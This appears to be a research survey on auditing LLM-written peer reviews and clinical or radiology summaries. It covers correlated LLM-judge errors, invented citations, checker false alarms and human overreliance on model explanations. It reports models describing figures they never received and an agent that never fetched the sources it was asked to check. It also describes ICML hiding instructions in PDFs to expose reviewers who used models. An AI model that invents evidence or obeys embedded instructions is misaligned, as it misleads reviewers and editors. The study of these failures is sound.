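Using several LLM judges may catch false claims that a single judge would miss. If three judges each miss 30% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same false claim only 2.7% of the time. Zhou and Lin (2026) tested whether the mistakes are independent in *JuryProbe*.

One study changed either a number or a name in true statements from FEVER, a collection of claims checked against Wikipedia. Three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, then accepted or rejected the claims without a source to check. The main comparison covers only the false claims that GPT-4o rejected, in order to leave out claims too obscure for any model.

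| | Changed number | Changed name |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 214 | 286 |
| Accepted by all three judges | 15.9% | 3.1% |
| Expected if mistakes were independent | 5.1% | 0.17% |
| Observed rate divided by expected rate | 3.1 | 18.1 |
| Accepted by all three with a trusted reference | 0% | 0% |

The three judges unanimously accepted wrong numbers three times as often as they would have if their mistakes had been independent, and wrong names 18 times as often. Wrong numbers were still the bigger problem, because the panel unanimously accepted about one in six of them.

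Some claims are harder to judge than others, and models trained on similar text will tend to get the same ones wrong. Restricting the test to claims that GPT-4o could reject reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, as Zhou and Lin acknowledge. Whatever the cause, the panel's second and third votes add much less than they appear to. Sending only the disputed claims to a person would not help either, because the judges agree on the hard claims.

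The panel was also bad at recognizing true claims. Among all claims with numbers, a majority of judges accepted 58% of the true ones and 43% of the false ones. All three judges accepted 27% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, so if half of the claims were false, about 42% of the unanimously accepted claims would be false. For names, that share would be about 8%.

When given a trusted reference, the same judges accepted every true claim and rejected every false one. That test was easy because each false claim differed from its reference in one detail. A harder test used 190 false scientific claims and abstracts of published papers that were not written to match the claims. The three judges unanimously accepted 10 of the claims without the abstracts and none with them. A panel of larger models, two of them with at least 70 billion parameters, did no better without evidence, unanimously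 accepting 21 of the same claims. This panel accepted 44 false claims by majority vote, but the number fell to 2 when it rechecked the claims it had accepted against the abstracts.

The panel needs relevant evidence to judge claims reliably. A simple keyword search, which selected up to three sentences as evidence, found something relevant for only 44% of the false claims. With this evidence, the small panel accepted fewer false claims (2%, down from 21%), but also fewer true ones (33%, down from 60%). It therefore rejected about two-thirds of the true claims, which would give an editor a large number of false alarms.

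Judges caught more self-contradictory claims when they had no source to check against. Zhou and Lin also wrote 300 such claims, and a majority of the judges accepted only 4 of them without a reference, but 42 with one. The judges may have compared each claim with the reference and overlooked the contradiction inside it. So even when the paper is available, it is worth having software check a review for contradictions without showing it the paper.

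### How many citations are invented?

A citation is easier to check because databases list most published research. A reader without the paper can look up whether the cited work exists. People rarely do this, and even the NASA scientists reading about their own papers mostly overlooked false citation details. Software can check millions of references this way.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Software searched for each reference's title in two research databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95% of them. A language model then removed items that were not academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% without a match. A Google Scholar search found some of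 those.

A title that matches nothing in the databases may be invented, but it may also contain a typing error or belong to a work they don't cover. Such failures occurred at a fairly steady rate until late 2022, before language models were in wide use. Zhao and colleagues used that rate as a baseline and counted only the excess. For example, if 1.0% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.4% had none in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% of the 2025 references were invented, without having to decide which ones.

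By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. Extending the trend to the end of the year gave an estimated 146,932 invented citations in 2025.

The baseline assumes that ordinary failures to match references stayed as common as before. If authors began citing more works that the databases miss, the excess would include some real works. Still, one reason to think that language models explain much of the rise is that fields whose abstracts show more signs of machine writing also have more unmatched references, with a correlation of 0.44 across subfields. The estimate may also be too low, because a real title with false authors counts as a match.

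Such references are easy to miss because most affected papers contain only a few, mixed in with real ones. When bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85% of their unmatched references remained.

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and colleagues, 2026), an audit published in *The Lancet*, looked for individual fabricated references in 2.5 million PubMed Central articles published between January 2023 and February 2026. It counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no existing publication. Among 97.1 million references, the audit found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 articles, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in it. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those articles. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of articles with at least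 one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, recalled in an interview with Lin Zichen (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checked all the references. A journal editor still found one that the chatbot had invented.

The two audits found the same trend but very different rates. By early 2026, the rate in the *Lancet* audit had reached 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, according to Lin Zichen. The audit checked about 39 references per paper, so this is roughly 0.014% of references. Zhao and colleagues' figure for the same archive, several months earlier, is 0.27%, almost twenty times as high. Much of the gap may come from the *Lancet* audit's exclusion of references without a PubMed identifier, reported by Practical Neurology,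 since a paper that doesn't exist usually won't have one. The audit also estimated how many of the references it flagged were actually fabricated, but not how many fabrications it missed, so its total is best read as a minimum.

Both audits mostly reflect older models. In 2023, 55% of the citations in short literature reviews by GPT-3.5 were fake. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a citation, though some other models still did. The check of AAAI's machine-written reviews similarly found one faulty citation in 1,356. Invented citations may therefore become less common, but existing ones will remain in the literature unless publishers correct them.

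Invented references can also make later checks less reliable. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. An invented title would pass if enough authors copied it, just as Model B's repeated answer passes a consistency test. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and are there only because other papers cite them.

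### Why recombined references slip through

A citation checker splits a reference into fields, such as title, authors and venue (the journal or conference), and compares them with the records in a database. Many false references are made of real parts. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, describes one that credits a conference paper to Amber Arnold, Tracy Camp, Wendy DuBow and Ivory Johnson. All four are prominent researchers in the field, so looking up each name would find a real person, but they did not write that paper or any other paper together that year. The page number was a better clue, because no paper in those proceedings starts on the page given.

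The fields therefore have to match one record together. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a checker that finds the closest papers in Semantic Scholar and scores each field from 0 to 100. The overall score is

S = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × venue

The checker labels a reference "verified" if it scores 80 or more, "partial" if it scores 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" if it scores lower. If the checker can't extract the authors or the venue, it uses the title's score instead. The first two rows below are invented, and the last two match references that the checker wrongly verified.

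| Reference | Title | Authors | Venue | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented title and authors | 45 | 0 | 30 | 31.5 | Likely hallucinated |
| Real title, wrong authors and venue | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | Partial |
| Real title, a third of the authors right, no venue | 100 | 33.3 | missing | 83.3 | Verified |
| Real title, no authors or venue extracted | 100 | missing | missing | 100 | Verified |

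A reference gets 60 points for a real title alone, and can get the rest from the title if other fields are missing. But the title was a weak sign that a reference was genuine. On 100 confirmed fabrications from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, the average title score was 62, while the average author score was 8. The checker flagged 94 of the 100, mostly because the listed authors matched no record. Of the six it missed, four had a missing or poorly matched author field. In the other two, most or all of the listed authors also matched, so these references may point to real papers with some other detail wrong. Neralla and colleagues suggest giving the author field more weight. They tested no genuine references, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

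*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on real references and on false ones with 14 kinds of error. Its labels record separately whether the permanent identifier (DOI) works, the title exists, the authors match, the venue is right, the fields are complete, and the databases agree. Language models working from memory caught nearly all the obvious errors, such as placeholder names and nonexistent venues. They did worst on plausible substitutions, where a real paper was listed with another paper's authors or a title differed from a real one by a word or two.

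False alarms were the bigger problem. The last column of the table is calculated for a conference where 2% of references are false, the rate Kim, Brendel and Reizinger consider realistic.

| Checker | False references found | Real references flagged | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 92% | 16% | 10% |
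| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a lookup tool | 99% | 43% | 4% |
| Rule-based checker, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% |

Access to databases made Claude Sonnet 4.6 flag far more genuine references. The two rows for it come from tests months apart, but the rate also rose more than threefold in tests run at the same time. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, and real papers are often missing from one database or another. A model without a database can also wrongly flag references to recent papers. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of references to papers from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those to papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which were published after its training data ended.

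The last checker in the table avoids most of these errors by applying fixed rules first and passing only the uncertain references to the language model. Its scores are a best case, because the researchers developed the rules alongside the test. Even at those scores, about two in three of its flags would be wrong. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger recommend treating a reference as suspect only when several databases lack it or a record conflicts with it, and leaving the decision to a person.

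Other evidence supports a human check. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated after a conservative manual review. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checking tools on documents with invented citations and found that errors in extracting references, incomplete records and gaps in the databases limited all five.

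### Tasks and terms have no register

Citation lookup covers only a small part of most reviews. If a reviewer says that another group published the same method two years ago, a lookup can show whether the cited paper exists, but someone has to read the paper to find out whether it contains the method. According to Zhao and colleagues, real citations that don't support the claim attached to them are more common than invented ones and harder to detect.

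Most plausible fabrications in a review are not citations, and no database lists every research task or technical term with the papers that use it. Even a complete list of tasks or datasets would show only that they exist. If CivicWire turned out to be real, a lookup would find it, but the review's claim about it would still be false.

A failed search is just as hard to interpret. A search for "span-lattice calibration" might return nothing because a language model made the term up, because other researchers use a different name for the technique, or because the authors introduced it in the paper under review, as often happens in new papers. Before publication, a search for "Kestrel" would also find nothing, although it is the one name in the review that is certainly right.

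## How should an audit be run so that its findings can be trusted?

An editor who has both the review and the paper can settle questions that no database can answer, and a language model can do much of the searching. But models used as auditors miss errors, report errors that don't exist, and describe material they never received. An audit therefore needs a procedure that catches these failures before anyone acts on its findings.

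### Asking for a review is a poor way to find errors

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, making sure that each error contradicted something else in the same paper. When prompted for an ordinary review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. A one-sentence instruction to cross-check the paper raised this to 22.2%. With the ordinary prompt, neither model found any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising.

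Half of the models' text-only reviews also described figures that Alharbi had not supplied, although the models were instructed to write "not assessable" when figures were missing. Supplying the figures made the reviews worse, because the models then found fewer errors and gave the papers higher scores.

Both models are old, and some newer ones do much better on similar tests. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with 978 lines of instructions on what to check.

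| Model | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% | 11% | 51% |

With the short request, Gemini 3.1 Pro found about as small a share as Alharbi's much older models, so using a recent model doesn't guarantee a careful check. The instructions don't have to be long, though. GPT-5.5 had detection rates of 69% and 76% with a concise version.

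The model may have noticed some of the missed errors but left them out of its review. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a reviewing system that keeps a working log, and it lists errors that appear in the log but not in the final review among the system's common failures. An auditor's prompt should ask for a verdict on every claim, because a model writing a review has to choose what to mention.

All these tests involve errors in the paper itself. Checking a review may be easier because the review supplies the claims to check, whereas a model searching a paper for mistakes must first decide which of several hundred statements to doubt.

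### Overall scores reward polish

Auditors may also be tempted to have a model score each review and to inspect only those that score worst. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 such measures of review quality on 674 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS and 4,044 machine rewrites that changed the wording but kept the reviewers' judgments and arguments. Graduate students compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals, and in 94% of their ratings they judged that both would give an author equivalent feedback.

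With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the rewrites scored significantly differently on 23 of the 29 measures. An overall score rose by 5.6 points out of 100, and comprehensiveness rose by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 5. Scores fell on another group of measures, which compare each review with one written by a person. In that group, technical accuracy fell by 0.42 points out of ten, although the technical content had not changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the same classification for 24 of the 29 measures.

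Some of these shifts are too small to matter. One of the 23 measures moved by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 5. The other six passed a stability test, which required the average change to be less than a fifth of the standard deviation of the changes. That margin is wider for a noisy measure, so passing doesn't prove a measure is precise. But the six mostly count or locate concrete things, such as how many insights a review contains or how much of it discusses methods.

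An audit should report on specific claims, because a single trustworthiness score could rank a polished review with an invented dataset above a clumsy but accurate one.

### One paper at a time, with its full text

Parekh and colleagues' model filled its tables with invented findings when given large batches of papers. They recommended using small batches, pasting the documents into the prompt, and checking every finding mechanically against the source. Their evidence for limiting batch size is weak, since the model may have invented the findings because it failed to open the papers.

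There is better evidence that models miss more inconsistencies in long documents. For *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025), experts edited long professional documents so that one part contradicted another. GPT-5 found 64% of the planted inconsistencies. Kensho, the company behind the test, later reported 76% for GPT-5.5 in *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026). That model found 92% of the inconsistencies in government labor reports but only 60% in bond disclosures, which are much longer. The two kinds of document differ in other ways too, but detection generally fell as length increased. Putting several papers into one prompt makes the text even longer and has little benefit beyond convenience.

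The model needs the text of each cited paper, not just a link or a search tool. Zubeldia and colleagues let Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch files, look up the papers cited in their test documents, but it never fetched any. Their own system, Skepthical, must retrieve each cited paper before judging a claim about it. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 47% of the planted citation errors, compared with 27% for Claude Code with the same instructions. It had no such lead in machine learning, perhaps because the models already knew that literature. A paper under review is new to every model, so the astrophysics result is probably the better guide to peer review.

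Testing a model on an excerpt can also give misleading results. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) audits a test in which models answered questions about excerpts from company filings, while the people who wrote the correct answers had read the whole filing. When the evidence lay outside the excerpt, the model had no way to answer, and its failure was scored as a sign that the question was difficult. An audit of a review can go wrong in the same way if software silently cuts off the appendices. Auditors can discover this later if they have recorded exactly which text the model received.

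### Match every quotation

A model can invent the evidence for a finding as easily as the finding itself. An audit can guard against this by requiring two verbatim quotations for each discrepancy, one from the review and one from the paper, and using ordinary software to search for both. If the model quotes the sentence "We evaluate only on HarborNews" from the fictional Kestrel paper and the search does not find it, someone should check the paper before the finding goes any further.

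The search should ignore differences in spacing and line-end hyphens, which often change when software extracts text from a PDF. Otherwise it will reject genuine quotations. The search can't show whether a genuine quotation supports the verdict. For a claim that something is missing, the record should list the terms the auditor searched for and the sections they searched.

Numbers and equations allow a stricter check. When Zubeldia and colleagues assessed complaints about numbers, one model turned each complaint into a calculation, a second model call checked that the numbers were in the paper, and a program then did the arithmetic. Complaints about mathematics especially need this stricter check. On unaltered papers, 30% of the frontier systems' mathematical complaints in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were clearly false, compared with 3% of their complaints about general issues.

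### Allow "cannot be determined", and enforce it

With a verdict like Peerify's "Not Determined", a checker doesn't have to guess when the paper doesn't settle a claim. But offering the option isn't enough, because Alharbi's models had one for missing figures and often failed to use it. Software can track which figures it gives the model and set the verdict to "cannot be determined" for any claim about a figure the model didn't receive.

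Auditors should report the share of undetermined claims alongside their other results. Otherwise, a checker could look very accurate by declining to judge difficult claims.

### A wide screen, then a strict second check

Different models miss different errors, so combining them finds more. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information that a careful reader would expect to find, such as one paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures.

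Combining systems also produces more comments to read. The 11 systems in Litvak's main comparison produced 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many were wrong. A list that long is too much to act on directly, so a broad search needs a second stage that discards most of the comments.

The second stage can be another model, a person, or both. In *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), two models audited 100 sets of facts extracted from papers without seeing each other's results. They disagreed on eight. A third model checked these against the source passages, confirming five errors and rejecting three. Rechecking only the disagreements saves work, but it leaves errors that both auditors miss, and models tend to make the same mistakes, as Zhou and Lin's panels showed. A person should also check a random sample of the claims that passed.

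Reading flags by hand can reveal errors in the auditor's instructions. *RealCompanion* (2026) describes a test set audited by a model that had no part in building it. The first instructions misdescribed some of the correct answers, and fixing the instructions removed hundreds of flags. Even then, people confirmed only half to three-quarters of the flags in the groups they read.

Some flags that look like false alarms are correct. In 50 research papers, GPT-5 flagged 196 possible inconsistencies beyond those that experts had planted. Lovering and colleagues judged 136 of the 196 (69%) to be real mistakes that the original authors had missed. Scoring the model only against the planted errors would have counted all 136 as false alarms.

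Organizers can test their procedure before relying on it. They could add known false claims to copies of a few dozen old reviews, mix in unaltered copies, and run the whole audit without telling the people who check the flags which copies are which. The altered copies would give an estimate of recall, and the unaltered ones would show how often the audit flags a sound review. A few hand-checked reviews with natural errors would also help.

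### Do explanations help the person who decides?

A person at the end of the process is a safeguard only if they can tell when the model is wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) with 80 people, who each judged 20 difficult claims, half of them false. One group saw only the claims. The other four also saw Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation based on those passages, both of these, or ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim.

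Overall, people were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with passages and 74% with explanations. People also worked faster with explanations, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong on 22% of the claims, and on those its explanations substantially reduced people's accuracy.

| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
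|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people with no help. Many said the explanations looked convincing because they quoted the passages, even when the quotations were wrong. Adding the passages to the explanation didn't clearly solve the problem, although with 16 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

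On these figures, people with explanations do better overall than people with passages once the model is right more than about 70% of the time, as current models usually would be. But a human check is meant to catch the model's remaining mistakes, and explanations hurt most when the model is wrong.

In a later experiment, people had to compare answers with a document, which is closer to checking a review. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people judge answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were plausible but false, such as the wrong location for a study. Each person had the full article, three retrieved paragraphs, or a model's explanation. The last two columns below are estimates from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were false.

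| Material provided | Time per answer | True answers accepted | False answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 84% | 81% |
| Explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 40% |

Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, at 81% to 86%, so it does not show how many false answers the explanation group accepted. For answers that summarized several points, people with the full article were more accurate than those with explanations.

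Irons and colleagues deliberately made the explanations one-sided by instructing the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A model asked for a neutral verdict would probably mislead people less often. However, Si and colleagues asked for one and found that people still followed it when it was wrong.

Explanations seem less harmful when readers can easily reach the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on checking an AI system's verdicts, the evidence mattered most to participants whether or not they also had an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this experiment, reports that explanations did not increase overreliance and that people often used the evidence to spot misleading explanations. This is more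 encouraging than Si and colleagues' result for passages and explanations together. The results may differ because the interfaces presented the evidence differently.

General warnings help less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which 400 people received a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that only implied an answer. Each reduced overreliance in some conditions but generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after relying on the model when they shouldn't have.

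For an audit, these results favor a display like Ghorbanpour and colleagues', which shows each claim next to the paper. The editor could record a judgment before seeing the model's verdict, so that the verdict can't influence the first reading. Neither Si and colleagues nor Irons and colleagues tested that order.

### What conferences do about false claims

ICLR's 2026 policy on language models holds reviewers responsible for any falsehood a model puts into their reviews. In November 2025, ICLR announced that reviewers who posted very poor reviews with false claims, misrepresentations or hallucinated references could have their own submissions rejected without review. It asked authors to send evidence to the area chairs confidentially, and used AI-text detectors only to decide which reviews the chairs should examine.

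The chairs treated a detector's flag as one sign of low quality among others. Reviewers who repeatedly submit low-quality reviews lose their place in the reviewer pool. The ICLR retrospective does not say how many reviewers, if any, had a paper rejected because of a false claim.

ICLR went further with invented references in submitted papers, where the evidence is easier to check. Its software had a high rate of false alarms, flagging, for example, references to real papers whose foreign titles had been translated into English. Area chairs therefore examined the flags, program chairs checked them again, and at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected the papers confirmed to contain invented references and gave authors a way to appeal.

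ICML, another large machine learning conference, had two policies for reviewers in 2026. Policy A banned reviewers from using language models. Policy B let them use the models to understand a paper, find related work and polish the final text, but not to summarize the paper, suggest its strengths and weaknesses, or write the review. Under both policies, hallucinated content could lead to disciplinary action.

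However, the penalties ICML reported were for breaking Policy A, under which reviewers agreed not to use a language model. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organizers hid instructions in each PDF telling a model to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. They found 795 reviews that broke the policy, written by 506 reviewers, and a person checked every case. ICML then rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers.

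This method is very unlikely to accuse an innocent reviewer. The organizers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one of the Policy A reviews at 0.0001. But the method detects only that a reviewer broke a promise, and Agarwal and colleagues do not judge the quality of the reviews.

ICLR's newer *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* could make it easier to trace a false claim. Reviewers who use a model for any part of a review must also submit the original assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. If the reviewer wrote HarborNews in the original and CivicWire appears in the polished version, the model introduced the error. The reviewer is still responsible for it, but polishing a review carelessly is a different offense from not reading the paper.

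### Wrong accusations and missed errors

How certain an editor needs to be depends on what happens next. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged claim really is false, *W* the cost of acting on a wrong flag, and *M* the cost of leaving a real error alone. Acting is worthwhile if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means that

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

Asking a reviewer to point to the relevant passage takes a few minutes and causes little embarrassment. If a wrong request is a tenth as bad as a missed error, the request is worth making whenever *p* is above 9%. Rejecting the reviewer's own papers can waste months of several people's work. If a wrong rejection is 20 times as bad as a missed error, rejection is justified only when *p* is above 95%.

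By this reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7's flags in Lin and colleagues' test would justify a question but not a penalty, since 85% of them were right. About 7% of the flags from their trained detector were right, which is not quite enough to justify even a question until someone has compared the flagged claim with the paper.

The number of wrong flags also depends on how many reviews are checked. At its false-positive rate in that test, Claude would wrongly flag about 200 of the reviews at ICLR 2026. ICML could calculate that its error rate was tiny because it had chosen its phrases at random, but no such calculation exists for a judgment about what a sentence means.

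A missed error can also do harm, for example by leading an area chair to reject a paper for lacking a comparison that is in its appendix. The authors will usually point out a mistake like that, but they have little reason to correct a false statement in their favor. An audit therefore adds the most where a review is positive or where the authors get no chance to respond.

A wrong flag can also discredit a fair criticism and lead the chair to accept a paper with a serious flaw. Before anyone discounts a criticism, the reviewer should therefore see the passage that supposedly refutes it and have a chance to answer.

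Once a person has confirmed that a claim is false, the chair can disregard it without deciding whether the reviewer was dishonest. One wrong dataset name is weak evidence of misconduct, much weaker than several invented experiments in the same review. ICLR's request for reports of reviews with "many hallucinated references or false claims" reflects that difference.

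## Do the same patterns appear in medical and legal text?

Many do. Unsupported claims in medical and legal text are also fairly rare per sentence and hard to notice without the source, and software finds some kinds more easily than others. But one reversed word can do far more harm in a medical report than in a peer review, and a legal argument usually relies on many source documents instead of one.

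### Clinical summaries

The largest hand count of errors covers clinical notes drafted by language models. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The hallucination rate was 1.47% and the omission rate was 3.45%. The clinicians considered 44% of the hallucinations significant, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment.

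That is about one significant hallucination in every 155 sentences. If the errors fall at random, a 20-sentence note has a 26% chance of containing at least one hallucination and a 12% chance of containing a significant one. The rates combine 18 experimental configurations, so any one of them could do better or worse.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits and found that the average error had a low potential for harm. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the average can be low even if a large minority of errors could change a patient's treatment.

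Physicians also seem to notice omissions more than hallucinations. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on a summary tool built into a record system. The inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than hallucinations, though they may have overlooked some plausible hallucinations. One that they caught was a single wrong word in a summary, which described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" instead of "moderate".

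People make such mistakes too, as they do in peer review. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated primary care records, and clinicians found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in those by other clinicians. They labeled only one of the 11 a hallucination, a statement that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the disease was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor increased it because the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and the repeat blood test had not yet taken place. The dose change was real and the invented reason is a common one, so a reader without the record would have no reason to doubt the statement.

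### Planted errors in radiology reports

A radiology report usually has a findings section, which describes the image, and an impression, which gives the conclusions. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), Sun, Teichman and colleagues had GPT-4 plant errors in chest X-ray reports, often by making the two sections disagree. They then asked models to name the type of error. The table shows how many of the planted errors two models found.

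| Planted error | GPT-4 | Llama-3-70B, trained on such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right swapped | 85% | 72% |
| Finding negated, or a negation removed | 75% | 69% |
| Wrong change since the last scan | 64% | 64% |
| Misheard word, such as "chloral" for "pleural" | 39% | 76% |

These results don't establish that negation is harder to detect than a wrong location. When two experts checked 48 of the supposed negation errors, only 30 were genuine, compared with 63 of 66 swapped-side errors. In most of the other 18, GPT-4 had left the finding out of the impression instead of contradicting it. Both models are also old now, and a model got no credit for noticing an error if it named the wrong type.

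Sun and colleagues then ran the two models on 55,339 real reports from a New York hospital. The models agreed on an error in 606 of them, or 1.1%. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of the flagged reports. Both confirmed the error in 99 (a precision of 50%), and at least one confirmed it in 163 (82%). Nobody checked the reports that the models had passed, so the models' recall on real errors is unknown.

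False findings are easier for models to count than missing ones. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 planted one to three errors in each radiology report, and other models compared the altered report with the original. The measure was Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of counts rank the reports identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.87 to 0.91 for false findings and about 0.75 for missing ones. All the models tested undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one.

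The models had more trouble with wrong locations in this comparison than in Sun and colleagues' test. On reports whose errors had not been planted, the models' counts agreed with experts' at 0.52 to 0.59 for false and missing findings, but only at 0.26 to 0.47 for rarer errors, including wrong locations. Their rarity may explain part of the gap. Swapped sides were also easier to detect in Sun and colleagues' test, because the correct side often appeared elsewhere in the same report.

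Newer models catch most serious errors but often flag harmless rewording. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 200 pairs of chest X-ray reports that differed in a clinically significant way and 200 pairs that differed only trivially. Each model took a one-step test, in which it found and graded the differences together, and a two-step test, in which it listed the differences before grading them.

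| Model | Serious errors caught, one step | Harmless changes accepted, one step | Serious errors caught, two steps | Harmless changes accepted, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% | 95.0% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% | 98.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% | 65.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% | 95.5% | 9.0% |

With the two-step procedure, GPT-5.1 raised fewer false alarms, accepting many more of the harmless changes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted many fewer. A hospital would therefore need to test the exact model and prompt it planned to use.

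Specialists also disagree about which errors matter. For *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote three altered versions of each of 100 CT reports, planting up to seven errors per version. Radiologists compared each version with the original, without knowing what the model had changed. They recorded about 70% to 84% as many errors as the model had planted, so they probably missed some. The researchers had intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the false findings insignificant. Two radiologists agreed less in their counts of significant errors (Kendall's tau of 0.40) than in their counts of all errors (0.69).

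### Findings that fit any patient

Some false findings in model-written radiology reports seem to be ones the model often includes whatever the scan shows. Corbière and colleagues found that one model, Merlin, mentioned a hysterectomy in its reports for 84% of abdominal scans, and for 86% of those whose original report described a prostate. Anyone who knows the patient is a man can reject that claim. Another model, CT-CHAT, reported atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, for 57% of chest scans whose original report mentioned it and 49% of those whose report did not. Atelectasis is plausible in almost any patient, so a reader needs the scan to tell the false reports from the true ones.

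Such additions are common enough to make many generated CT reports worse than a fixed template in which everything is normal. In 38 of 41 tests, the models' reports contained more significant errors than the template. Several chest X-ray models did better than their template, though.

### Why one "no" matters so much

Radiology reports contain many negative statements. Sun and colleagues' template for a normal chest X-ray includes the line "No focal opacities, pneumothorax or pleural effusion." Without the first word, a healthy patient appears to have three abnormalities, including a collapsed lung. Adding "no" before "fracture" hides an injury. Both errors read naturally, and the rest of the report may not expose them, because each line often covers a separate finding. In a peer review, a wrong "not" is more likely to contradict a later paragraph about the same experiment.

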